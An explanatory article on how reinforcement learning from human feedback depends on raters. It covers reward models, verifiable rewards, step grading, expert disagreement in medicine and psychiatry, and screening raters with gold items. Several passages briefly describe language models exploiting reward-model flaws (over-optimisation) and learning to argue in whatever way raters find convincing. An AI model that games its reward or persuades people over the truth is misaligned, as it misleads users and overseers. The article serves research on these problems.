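# Why raters who can judge expert reasoning are a bottleneck in training language models on human feedback

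## How human judgements train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then use feedback to train it to answer questions well. The people who give the feedback are called raters (many papers say annotators or labelers).

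Most attentive adults can say which of two answers to an everyday request is better. Judging is harder when an answer's value depends on its reasoning, as with a forecast, an analysis of a proposed law or a research plan. Telling a sound argument from one that merely reads well takes skill and time, and there is usually no automatic check in these fields. The bottleneck claim is that if people with this skill are scarce, their scarcity may limit how well models learn to reason in such fields.

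### The training pipeline

A pretrained model has learned a great deal but has not been trained to answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and trivia about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other further training, answered in two sentences.

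*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful output. The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

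For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers, most of them from the partly trained model. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields one preference comparison, which consists of the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice between them. One reason to ask for choices instead of more example answers is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

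In the last stage of training, the model wrote far more answers than 40 contractors could read, so the researchers trained a second model to score answers in their place. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. The researchers adjusted it until the answers raters preferred tended to get higher rewards than the alternatives. The language model then wrote answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Without a safeguard like this, a language model can learn to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly, a failure called over-optimisation.

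The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own contractors and researchers.

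### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual one is a formula from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Say that A has a reward of 2.3 and B a reward of 1.3. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, because only the difference enters the formula. So a high reward on its own does not show that an answer is good. Nor does winning a comparison. The preferred answer is often only better than the alternative on the screen, as Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook,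 explains, and both answers may be wrong.

Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to rewards. Suppose that 100 raters read two analyses of a rent-control proposal and 73 of them choose A. The reward difference that best fits those choices is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. It comes out at 1 if the 73 followed both arguments and found a hole in B. It also comes out at 1 if they chose A because it was longer and sounded surer of itself, while B was correct. The formula describes what raters choose. It has no term for why they chose it, and none for whether they were right. (In its basic form it also treats all raters as alike, although, as Liu and colleagues note, real ones differ in expertise and attention.)

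The InstructGPT figures measure agreement, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The reward models therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would, but none of the three figures measures how often raters picked the better-reasoned answer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" that stands in for solving the problem correctly, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog.

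Developers can also train a language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that rewrites the reward as a measure of how much more probable the language model makes an answer than it did before this training. Developers can then put the language model itself into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the model until the formula fits the raters' choices. This is simpler, but it still depends on the same choices. The paper opens with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it half the time. Preference data can teach that distinction only if the raters' choices favour the truth, and raters who hold the misconception will tend to favour answers that repeat it.

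### Verifiable rewards and where they stop

For some tasks, a program can mark the answer without a rater. The resulting score is called a verifiable reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which an answer scores 1 if it matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual checkers. Algebra programs such as SymPy and proof checkers such as Lean check mathematics, and unit tests run code and compare its output with the expected result. A database lookup can check some factual answers, and the result of a game can serve as its score.

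The appeal is mostly practical. *What Broke & Why* (2026) observes that a checking program gives the same score every time, instantly and at almost no cost. A reward model, by contrast, is another large model to run, and it has flaws that the language model can learn to exploit. The term dates from the first Tülu 3 release in late 2024. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) credits DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, with making large-scale training on verifiable rewards central to the recipe. R1's reinforcement learning used little computing by later standards. The RLHF Book puts it at 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, and reports that reinforcement learning's share of computing has grown quickly since.

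Even in mathematics and code, checks miss some errors. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with checks that are reliable in only one direction. Code that fails a unit test is probably wrong, but code that passes may still contain errors that nobody thought to test for. Marking a mathematics problem by its final answer has a similar weakness, since a muddled derivation that reaches the right number earns full marks. These gaps are small compared with the problem in fields that have no answer key.

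Forecasting comes closest to having an answer key. Once the outcome is known, anyone can score the probability a model gave, for instance by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't (the Brier score). *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model on outcomes in this way. However, outcomes arrive late, so a forecast about 2035 can't be scored in time to train a model now. A single outcome is also weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning, since a 70% forecast may have been good even if the event doesn't happen. It takes many resolved questions to distinguish skill from luck, and even then the score doesn't assess the reasoning behind the probabilities.

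Answers are harder to check in policy, research planning and philosophy. When a government adopts one policy, nobody can observe what the alternative would have done in the same country over the same years, and often the dispute is partly about how to weigh the results. A research plan may take years to produce results, may fail through bad luck, and can't be tested against rival plans that nobody carries out. In philosophy, a program can at best confirm that a conclusion follows from formally stated premises. The main question is usually whether to believe the premises, and no later event answers it. To train a model to reason well about these subjects, a developer needs someone to judge the reasoning.

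### Human judgement in training in 2026

Verifiable rewards have made raters less central to training, but developers still need them. The RLHF Book divides training after pretraining into imitation of good answers, preference training, and training on verifiable rewards. It describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Training recipes have also become more elaborate. Lambert and Timbers describe a pattern that spread during 2026, in which developers train several specialist models in different domains and then train a single general model to match them. NVIDIA used more than ten such specialists to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, in areas including mathematics, code and reasoning.

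These recipes still use human preferences. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 learned from human preference and safety signals as well as task-specific feedback. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, the company also uses preference data to check whether a better benchmark score has made the model better for its users. This check is sensible because many requests have no answer key. In the InstructGPT data from 2022, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering, which are easier to mark automatically, made up about 18%. Use has surely changed since then.

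It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of this human input is expert judgement of reasoning. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. He adds that much of the remaining human effort goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. Some developers use the human judgement they have on more examples by writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model applies. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends heavily on the quality of that model.

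Developers may ask raters mainly about style because verifiable rewards already teach models enough about reasoning, and the reasoning habits they learn in mathematics carry over to policy. If so, the shortage of expert raters hardly matters. But developers may also do this because style is what the available raters can judge, in which case the shortage has already shaped how they train their models. The published recipes are compatible with both explanations.

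### The bottleneck claim

The claim that expert raters are a bottleneck has three parts, and each needs its own evidence. Few people can reliably tell good expert reasoning from bad, each judgement from those who can is costly, and a model learns what its raters reward, including what they reward by mistake.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is an early survey of these concerns. It divides the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would need another method or an extra safeguard. It does not measure how much any of them holds training back. It also predates the rise of verifiable rewards, so the concerns it raises about human feedback now apply to a smaller part of training.

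In their survey, Casper and colleagues class selecting raters who give good feedback as a tractable problem, but people's inability to evaluate difficult work as a fundamental one. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which raters with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Better recruitment will ease the bottleneck if able raters exist and are merely hard to find, but it will not help much if hardly anyone can judge the work.

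Cost is a separate problem from scarcity, because even a common skill is expensive when each judgement takes an afternoon. Casper and colleagues regard the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental. Lambert describes preference-data projects that cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and vendors so short of people that buyers must book mathematics or coding work weeks ahead. Some developers have a great deal of money, which can solve the problem of cost but not an absence of competent judges.

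According to the survey, reward models learn what people approve of, which can differ from what is good for them, and a language model in training will exploit the difference. If that holds for reasoning, a developer who settles for weaker raters gets a model that argues in whatever way those raters find convincing. It may not hold, because a model that has learned a good deal about sound argument from pretraining or mathematics may need only rough feedback, and could end up reasoning better than its raters. A shortage of expert raters would then add expense and inconvenience but limit the model much less.

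## Specifying the judgement that raters should reproduce

A developer must decide which verdicts are right before it can tell good raters from bad ones, but rating instructions often leave that open. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's contractors to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that a contractor might apply OpenAI's idea of harm, the public's or their own. He suspects that such vague instructions partly explain why raters so often disagree.

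### Whose verdict counts

Coyne distinguishes three models of the role of raters. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers can overrule any verdict they think is wrong. In the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, so the designers have reason to listen even when they disagree. In the authority model, raters decide on behalf of the public, and their verdicts count because of whom they represent.

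Each model leads to different advice on choosing and checking raters. The evidence model has two rows because raters can supply evidence either about facts or about what a community thinks.

| Model | Whom to choose | How to check them |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or with each other |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise or good judgement | Compare them with each other |
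| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Don't use agreement, since differences of opinion are part of what the designers want to learn |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels |

InstructGPT's makers mostly followed the extension model, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as the evidence model. An applicant with unusual but well-founded opinions would have had a better chance of being accepted at Anthropic.

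Coyne thinks developers should rely on different people's judgement for different questions. He would mostly leave a chatbot's tone of voice to its designers, ask people with relevant knowledge whether a drug dose is correct, and let a representative body decide whether the chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy.

The evidence model seems right for reasoning, because the designers' liking an argument doesn't make it valid. The designers still have to choose the standard. They might want raters to reproduce a careful expert's verdict rather than a typical customer's. Coyne argues that if the designers want to track an independent standard, they should select raters for their ability to track it, whether or not the raters resemble the designers.

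A rater who models an expert is therefore predicting which answer a careful expert would prefer, and the prediction may differ from the rater's own opinion. Someone who isn't offended by a joke can still say correctly that most people would be. Similarly, someone who expects a government to fall can recognise that a particular argument for its fall is bad.

Raters can reproduce an expert's judgement of an argument only if they can follow the argument. Raters who can't follow it can still guess at what experts usually like, such as caveats and citations, and a model trained on those guesses will learn to produce caveats and citations.

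### The verdict after reflection

Experts give hasty answers too, so the target should be more demanding than an expert's first answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposes aiming for the answer someone would give if they could see and avoid their own biases, had access to all the knowledge in the world, and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The paper is about aligning AI with human values, but the definition also works for judgements about arguments.

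They give four reasons why people's direct answers fall short of the judgement that raters should reproduce. People have biases. People also tend to answer from quick intuition when slow deliberation would do better. They may lack the knowledge a question requires. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice can take knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions need more fields than anyone has mastered. Finally, some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, require more thinking than a person can do.

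The last reason is that the right answer can depend on the community. Irving and Askell give the example of a trust game, in which one player hands over money and another decides how much to return. A fair return in one community may be unfair in another. Asking previous players how much someone *should* return could reveal the local standard, but asking how much most people do return would not.

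More time would help raters who make snap judgements, but not raters who don't know enough law to assess a legal argument. A developer who wants better judgements therefore needs to know which of these problems its raters have.

Irving and Askell aren't sure that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. Moral judgement comes from a messy mix of brain processes, and removing our biases might not leave a perfectly rational person. They also expect some disagreements to remain after any amount of reflection.

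Nobody can collect the verdict of a person with unlimited time and knowledge, so a practical standard is the verdict a careful expert would reach after, say, a day with the two answers and their sources. A developer can pay experts to do this for a small sample of comparisons and measure how often the quicker raters reach the same verdict.

The definition also leaves open what kind of expert comes closest. Irving and Askell distinguish domain expertise from skill at judging, which they think might carry over between subjects even where knowledge doesn't. They note that political experts may forecast worse than non-experts, while some amateurs, known as superforecasters, have outperformed many professionals.

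### Two answers to a forecasting question

An invented example shows how these standards can come apart. A user asks whether a country's coalition government will fall within twelve months.

Answer A opens with the statement that the government will fall. It describes a row over the budget, quotes two ministers who have stopped speaking to each other, and gives a probability of 95%. The writing is vivid and the facts are correct.

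Answer B starts from a base rate of 25%, because 10 of 40 similar coalitions fell within a year. The budget row is worse than most, which is a reason to go higher, but the smaller party would lose seats in an early election, so it has a motive to stay. The final estimate is 40%, with a note that it should rise sharply if the smaller party's congress votes to leave.

A hurried rater would probably choose A, because it gives a clear, detailed answer and 40% can look like a refusal to commit.

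A domain expert, here a specialist in the country's politics, would check the details. She might know both ministers and have thought for months that the coalition was finished. If so, she may well choose A because she agrees with it. She might also know how often the two ministers have fallen out without anything happening, and choose B. Her knowledge doesn't determine whether she grades the argument or the conclusion.

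A rater modelling a careful reasoner would ask what justifies A's 95%. Most coalitions have rows, and nothing in A explains why this row is almost certain to end the government. The rater would choose B even if they personally expected the government to fall.

The cautious answer is not always the better one. If the smaller party has already signed an agreement to bring the government down, 95% may be about right and B is out of date. The base rate is also a poor guide if the 40 coalitions come from countries with quite different constitutions. A rater who is good at judging reasoning but doesn't know the country could miss both problems. If a developer's raters always reward a base rate and a hedge, the model will learn to add both to every answer.

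### What a rater of reasoning has to check

To choose B for good reasons, the rater first has to check whether the facts are true and whether they make the conclusion more likely. The ministers' quarrel is real, but it's weak evidence if ministers also quarrel in coalitions that survive. The rater then has to assess the base rate, which answer A lacks, and the choice of comparison cases behind it.

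The rater also has to consider calibration, which means that events given a probability of 40% happen about 40% of the time. Nobody can check that from one answer, but a rater can judge whether the stated confidence fits the evidence offered for it.

The steps also need to follow from one another. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) has a useful coding scheme for faults of this kind in language models' reasoning. It covers contradictions and invalid inferences, misreadings of the question, and shortcuts that skip a necessary step. It also has codes for reasoning that seems to have been made up after the answer and for lucky guesses, where a correct answer comes with wrong or irrelevant reasoning.

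Finally, the rater should ask whether the answer deals with the best objection to it. The best reason to doubt that the coalition will fall is probably the smaller party's motive for staying in government, which Answer B includes and Answer A omits.

An ordinary preference comparison records only the choice between A and B, and none of this checking.

### Grading the conclusion or the steps

One remedy is to collect a judgement on each step, which researchers call process supervision. They call feedback on the final result alone outcome supervision. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that under outcome supervision, the model's trainer can read every step but has no labels showing which steps are correct.

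Outcomes can be misleading, as the coalition example shows. Suppose the true chance of the government falling is 40%, as B estimates. If it falls, A's Brier score is 0.0025 and B's is 0.36 (lower is better). A developer who grades this one forecast by its outcome will therefore reward A four times in ten. Over many such questions, B's method would score better, averaging 0.24 against 0.54 for A's. Grading the reasoning steps could favour B straight away.

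The best-known evidence for grading steps comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on different kinds of feedback and used each one to pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. Reward models trained on step grades did better than those trained on outcome grades at every dataset size tested. In this comparison, a large reward model supplied the grades instead of humans.

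Part of the advantage of step grades over outcome grades came from solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which a final-answer check accepts. Lightman and colleagues warn that their set of mathematics problems arguably exaggerates this weakness. But step grades also beat outcome grades from the large reward model, which is better at catching such solutions, so these solutions can't explain all of the advantage.

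Right answers with faulty steps are common elsewhere too. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, labels each step in chains of reasoning. Of the chains with at least one step that was unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model had relied on a true fact it remembered from training. Other times it made an error and then corrected it. A rater probably shouldn't penalise a corrected error as heavily as one that carries through to the conclusion, so grading steps requires some judgement about which errors matter.

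Step grading is expensive, because an expert has to evaluate every step of every answer. *The Critical Horizon* describes a compromise in which the expert labels steps only at intervals. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports that semi-automatic methods have also made step labels cheaper in mathematics.

It isn't clear how well any of this works outside mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that mathematical reasoning usually follows clear steps with fairly unambiguous errors, and leaves open whether the results will carry over to fields like medicine and law. In the coalition forecast, someone can check that 10 out of 40 is 25%, but two careful experts could disagree about whether those 40 coalitions are the right comparison. Grading steps makes the disagreement easier to locate, but raters still need a standard.

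### Is there a stable verdict to reproduce?

The target judgement is only useful if careful experts give roughly consistent verdicts. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores of nine individual experts. The experts, three language processing researchers and six people working in the IT industry, had scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

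The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards. Lin and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. The averages below are simple means of their results for the nine experts.

| Method | What the method adds | Average accuracy | Range across experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Nothing beyond the proposal and a description of the quality to score | 16% | 2–34% |
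| Few-shot prompting | A few proposals with the expert's scores, placed in the prompt | 27% | 11–44% |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on the expert's scores | 33% | 22–46% |
| Model editing | Small, targeted changes to the model, using a few examples and the expert's professional background | 29% | 20–39% |

No method matched any expert's exact score even half the time. Exact matching is a harsh test, but after model editing, 42% of predictions were still at least two points away from the expert's score.

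Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, and added these to the information used for model editing. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one, and rose by two percentage points for the other. The largest fall was from 32% to 18%. Adding the experts' explanations of how they scored particular examples still left accuracy lower for seven experts than with background information alone.

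Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' criteria are partly tacit, meaning that experts use them without being able to put them fully into words. This is plausible, and if it is true, a page of instructions written by an expert would leave out some of what a rater needs to reproduce the expert's judgement.

But there are other explanations. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. Lin and colleagues tested only one small model and one editing method, which comes from research mostly about correcting facts. A person might make much better use of the same criteria.

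The results by quality are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Average accuracy under editing was 33–36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4% for innovativeness and 6% for whether the proposal met a real need. Lin and colleagues argue that the easier qualities are those a reader can judge from the proposal itself. Market size doesn't fit that explanation very well, since it is hard to tell from a proposal how many people would buy the product. Elsewhere in the paper, they list market size among the qualities that often require outside knowledge.

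The experts weren't consistent with themselves either. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores this covers, and the percentages would fit as few as eight. One point is also a modest change. But if experts do shift this much, a rater who perfectly matched an expert's first scores would look unreliable when compared with that expert's scores three months later.

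People can get better at applying written standards if someone revises the standards based on real cases. For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information. They turned the interviews into guidelines, had other specialists apply them to AI-generated answers, and rewrote the guidelines where the specialists disagreed.

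Their measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On classifying the sources that an answer cited, the revision raised alpha from 0.74 to 0.82. Specialists who had not helped to develop the guidelines then reached 0.83 on new examples. (Most of the team works at Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that the method works.)

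This contradicts Lin and colleagues less than it appears to, because a scholarly source is easier to define than an innovative product. The NewsBench guidelines had also been through several rounds of correction, whereas Lin's experts wrote down their criteria once.

The specialists agreed much more about whether an answer was politically neutral (an alpha of 0.72) than about whether factual claims were true (0.39). They judged neutrality using a flowchart that sorted questions by type and gave rules for each one, but for factual claims they had to decide how strict to be. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy problem. Specialists who knew the same facts could still differ over whether these justified the word "most".

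So experts can agree closely because they share a procedure, even if the procedure is a poor one. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could set the boundaries of neutrality differently.

### Expert error and legitimate disagreement

When two experts disagree, one or both may have made a mistake, or they may hold different but defensible standards. Irving and Askell's definition suggests that a mistake is a verdict the expert would withdraw after seeing a missing fact, hearing the other side's argument or having more time. If the experts still disagree after all of that, a developer should hesitate to call either of them wrong.

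Medicine has the most data on how often expert raters agree. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, includes physicians' judgements of whether a model's answer to a health question meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that HealthBench's creators found agreement between physicians ranging from 55% to 75% and called disagreement "inherent in the exercise".

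In an analysis of about 61,000 judgements by 186 physicians, the physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. Two people answering at random would agree on about 65% of cases if each said that the criterion was met 77% of the time, as the physicians did.

Some of this disagreement looks avoidable. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Apparently they can agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, but have more trouble when they have to guess what the patient meant. This suggests that a developer should give raters more context before concluding that it needs better raters.

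However, these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so removing the strictest and most lenient raters would change little. Most of the variation was specific to the case, and the data can't show how much of it came from carelessness, because no physician judged the same case twice.

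Psychiatry provides a clearer example of experts with different standards. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-generated responses to invented mental-health messages. Although the psychiatrists had first trained together on the rating scales for 90 minutes, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement between raters and measurement error. Responses on suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want a clear judgement, were among those the psychiatrists disagreed about most.

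The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a response was open enough about the limits of an AI. One of them gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 out of 5, and said in an interview afterwards that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. They disagreed because they were consistently applying different rules, not because either was careless.

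The interviews don't prove that both rules would survive reflection. People can give coherent reasons for a standard and still abandon it when they hear a good objection. With only three psychiatrists, it's also hard to say how common such differences are. But more training on the scales, or better-qualified psychiatrists, probably wouldn't have removed this disagreement.

Averaging the ratings can hide the problem. Jafari and colleagues calculated that the reliability of their psychiatrists' ratings rose from 0.27 for one rater to 0.53 for the average of three. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), in which clinicians rated advice on diabetes, reports the same figures to two decimal places.

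The match follows from the standard formula for the reliability of an average, which depends only on the reliability of one rater and the number of raters. The formula therefore gives the same improvement whether the raters made random slips or disagreed on principle. If they made slips, the average is closer to the truth. But the psychiatrists disagreed on principle, so averaging their 4 and 2 gives a 3 that neither of them believes, and a model trained to earn that average may satisfy neither psychiatrist's rule.

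Coyne proposes splitting the judgement into parts and choosing a model for each. In the coalition example, whether 10 of 40 similar governments fell is a question of fact, so the evidence model applies. It also applies to whether a budget row justifies raising the estimate from 25% to 95%. How much detail a user should get before seeing the estimate is a question of style, which the designers can settle.

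If the user had asked whether the smaller party *ought* to leave the government, the answer would depend partly on how to weigh stability against the party's promises. Careful experts could understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Coyne argues that raters can't supply evidence of the right answer when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Even with better experts, the designers would then have to use their own view or let a representative group decide.

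## Finding and screening raters

Developers usually recruit applicants, test them on questions with known answers, compare their verdicts with the researchers' own, give them a paid trial, and monitor the ones who stay. OpenAI and Anthropic published details of how they did this in 2021 and 2022. They mostly needed people to judge everyday answers, so their methods are only a starting point for finding people who can judge difficult arguments.

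### Recruiting applicants

OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers to customers' prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues set a 75% threshold for agreement on both tasks. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, looking for an average of about 6. Finally, applicants said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about. Only the ranking test had much to do with reasoning. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, ten had an undergraduate degree, seven had a master's and none had a doctorate.

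*WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and answer questions with references. The project's 56 contractors came from Upwork and a data vendor, and most had at least an undergraduate degree. The five most active did about half the work, so one poor hire among them could have affected a large share of the data.

Anthropic screened raters more loosely. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers invited US workers with a high qualification level on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs, to chat with a model and choose between its answers. They looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and reading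 a few conversations was easier than checking the workers' choices.

Anthropic's researchers later found that the crowdworkers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Crowdworkers often preferred answers containing links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking them. The researchers had hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for such errors. That hope was more reasonable because they had deliberately chosen tasks that people find intuitive and familiar. It seems much less reasonable for judging arguments, since a fluent writer may still miss a faulty inference.

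In 2026, buyers of expert work tend to start from credentials. *GIM* (2026), a paper introducing a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, describes a typical arrangement. The researchers wrote profiles of the people they wanted, and the vendor Labelbox found candidates and checked their credentials. The researchers then approved each person before Labelbox assigned any work. They were recruiting for a study of human performance, but a developer could recruit experts for training in the same way.

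Checking credentials removes people who don't know the subject, but it doesn't test whether a specialist will read carefully or judge an argument fairly when they dislike its conclusion. The specialist in the coalition example would have passed any credential check.

### Testing on gold items

A gold item is a test question whose correct answer the developer already knows. For reasoning, the applicant might read two analyses, one with a serious flaw, and say which is better. A test made of such items measures the skill the developer is paying for, but it has to be long.

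Suppose that one applicant in ten is strong and picks the better answer 85% of the time, while the rest are weak and pick it 70% of the time. A developer gives everyone 30 gold items and hires anyone who gets at least 24 right. About 85% of the strong applicants pass, compared with 16% of the weak ones. Out of 1,000 applicants, 85 of the 100 strong ones and 144 of the 900 weak ones pass, so only 37% of the people hired are strong.

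A longer test separates them better. If each item takes 20 minutes, the options look like this:

| Test | Strong applicants who pass | Weak applicants who pass | Share of those hired who are strong | Average hours per applicant | Applicant hours per strong rater hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items, 24 to pass | 85% | 16% | 37% | 10 | 118 |
| 100 items, 78 to pass | 98% | 5% | 69% | 33 | 341 |
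| 30 items, then 30 new ones for those who pass, 24 to pass each time | 72% | 3% | 76% | 12 | 171 |

Testing in two stages is much more efficient than the 100-item test, because most weak applicants leave after the first ten hours. But it also turns away more than a quarter of the strong applicants, which is a problem if there are few of them.

Screening improves the data less than one would expect from the hiring figures. Without any test, the average applicant would be right 71.5% of the time. Applicants who pass the 30-item test average 76%, and those who pass both stages average 81%.

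The results also depend heavily on how rare good judges are. If one applicant in a hundred is strong instead of one in ten, strong raters make up only 5% of those who pass the 30-item test and 22% of those who pass both stages. The developer can then make the test even longer or try to recruit from a group in which good judges are more common. Credentials are useful for finding such a group, even if they are a poor substitute for a test.

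### Who writes the answer key

All of these figures depend on the answer key being correct. To write the key for a hard argument, someone has to work out which analysis is better, and that takes the same skill the test is meant to find.

Suppose the developer asks one strong rater to write the answer key, and 85% of the key's verdicts are right. A strong applicant whose mistakes are unrelated to the key-writer's will match the key only 74.5% of the time, and a weak applicant 64%. The difference between them shrinks from 15 points to 10.5, and about three-quarters of the strong applicants would now fail the 100-item test. The developer could lower the pass mark, but it might not know that it should. The test also favours applicants who make the same mistakes as the key-writer, for instance because they studied under the same professor.

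Very hard items also take a lot of expert work to produce. Bartosz Naskręcki, a Polish mathematician, wrote a problem for FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. According to Science in Poland's *Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test no human could pass*, the solution runs to 13 pages, and he thinks a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to find an approach to a problem of this difficulty. Specialists refined the problems at a two-day meeting and discarded many proposals. A screening test can use easier items, but it needs dozens, and new ones whenever the old ones leak.

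It takes skill to recognise skill. A researcher who posts as johnswentworth (2023) gives the example of his uncle, who hired someone to write a simple app for his septic business and got a slow, buggy one. In the discussion of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, he argues that his uncle would have needed to know how to code to tell good developers from bad ones.

Other commenters replied that people often hire others to do things they couldn't do themselves, because checking work is easier than doing it. One pointed out that people can notice that software is slow without knowing how to code. This argument holds for apps, cars and phones, because users can see whether they work, but a policy analysis has no such behaviour to observe. A developer without expertise can notice that an analysis is badly written, but a fluent one built on a bad comparison will look fine to them.

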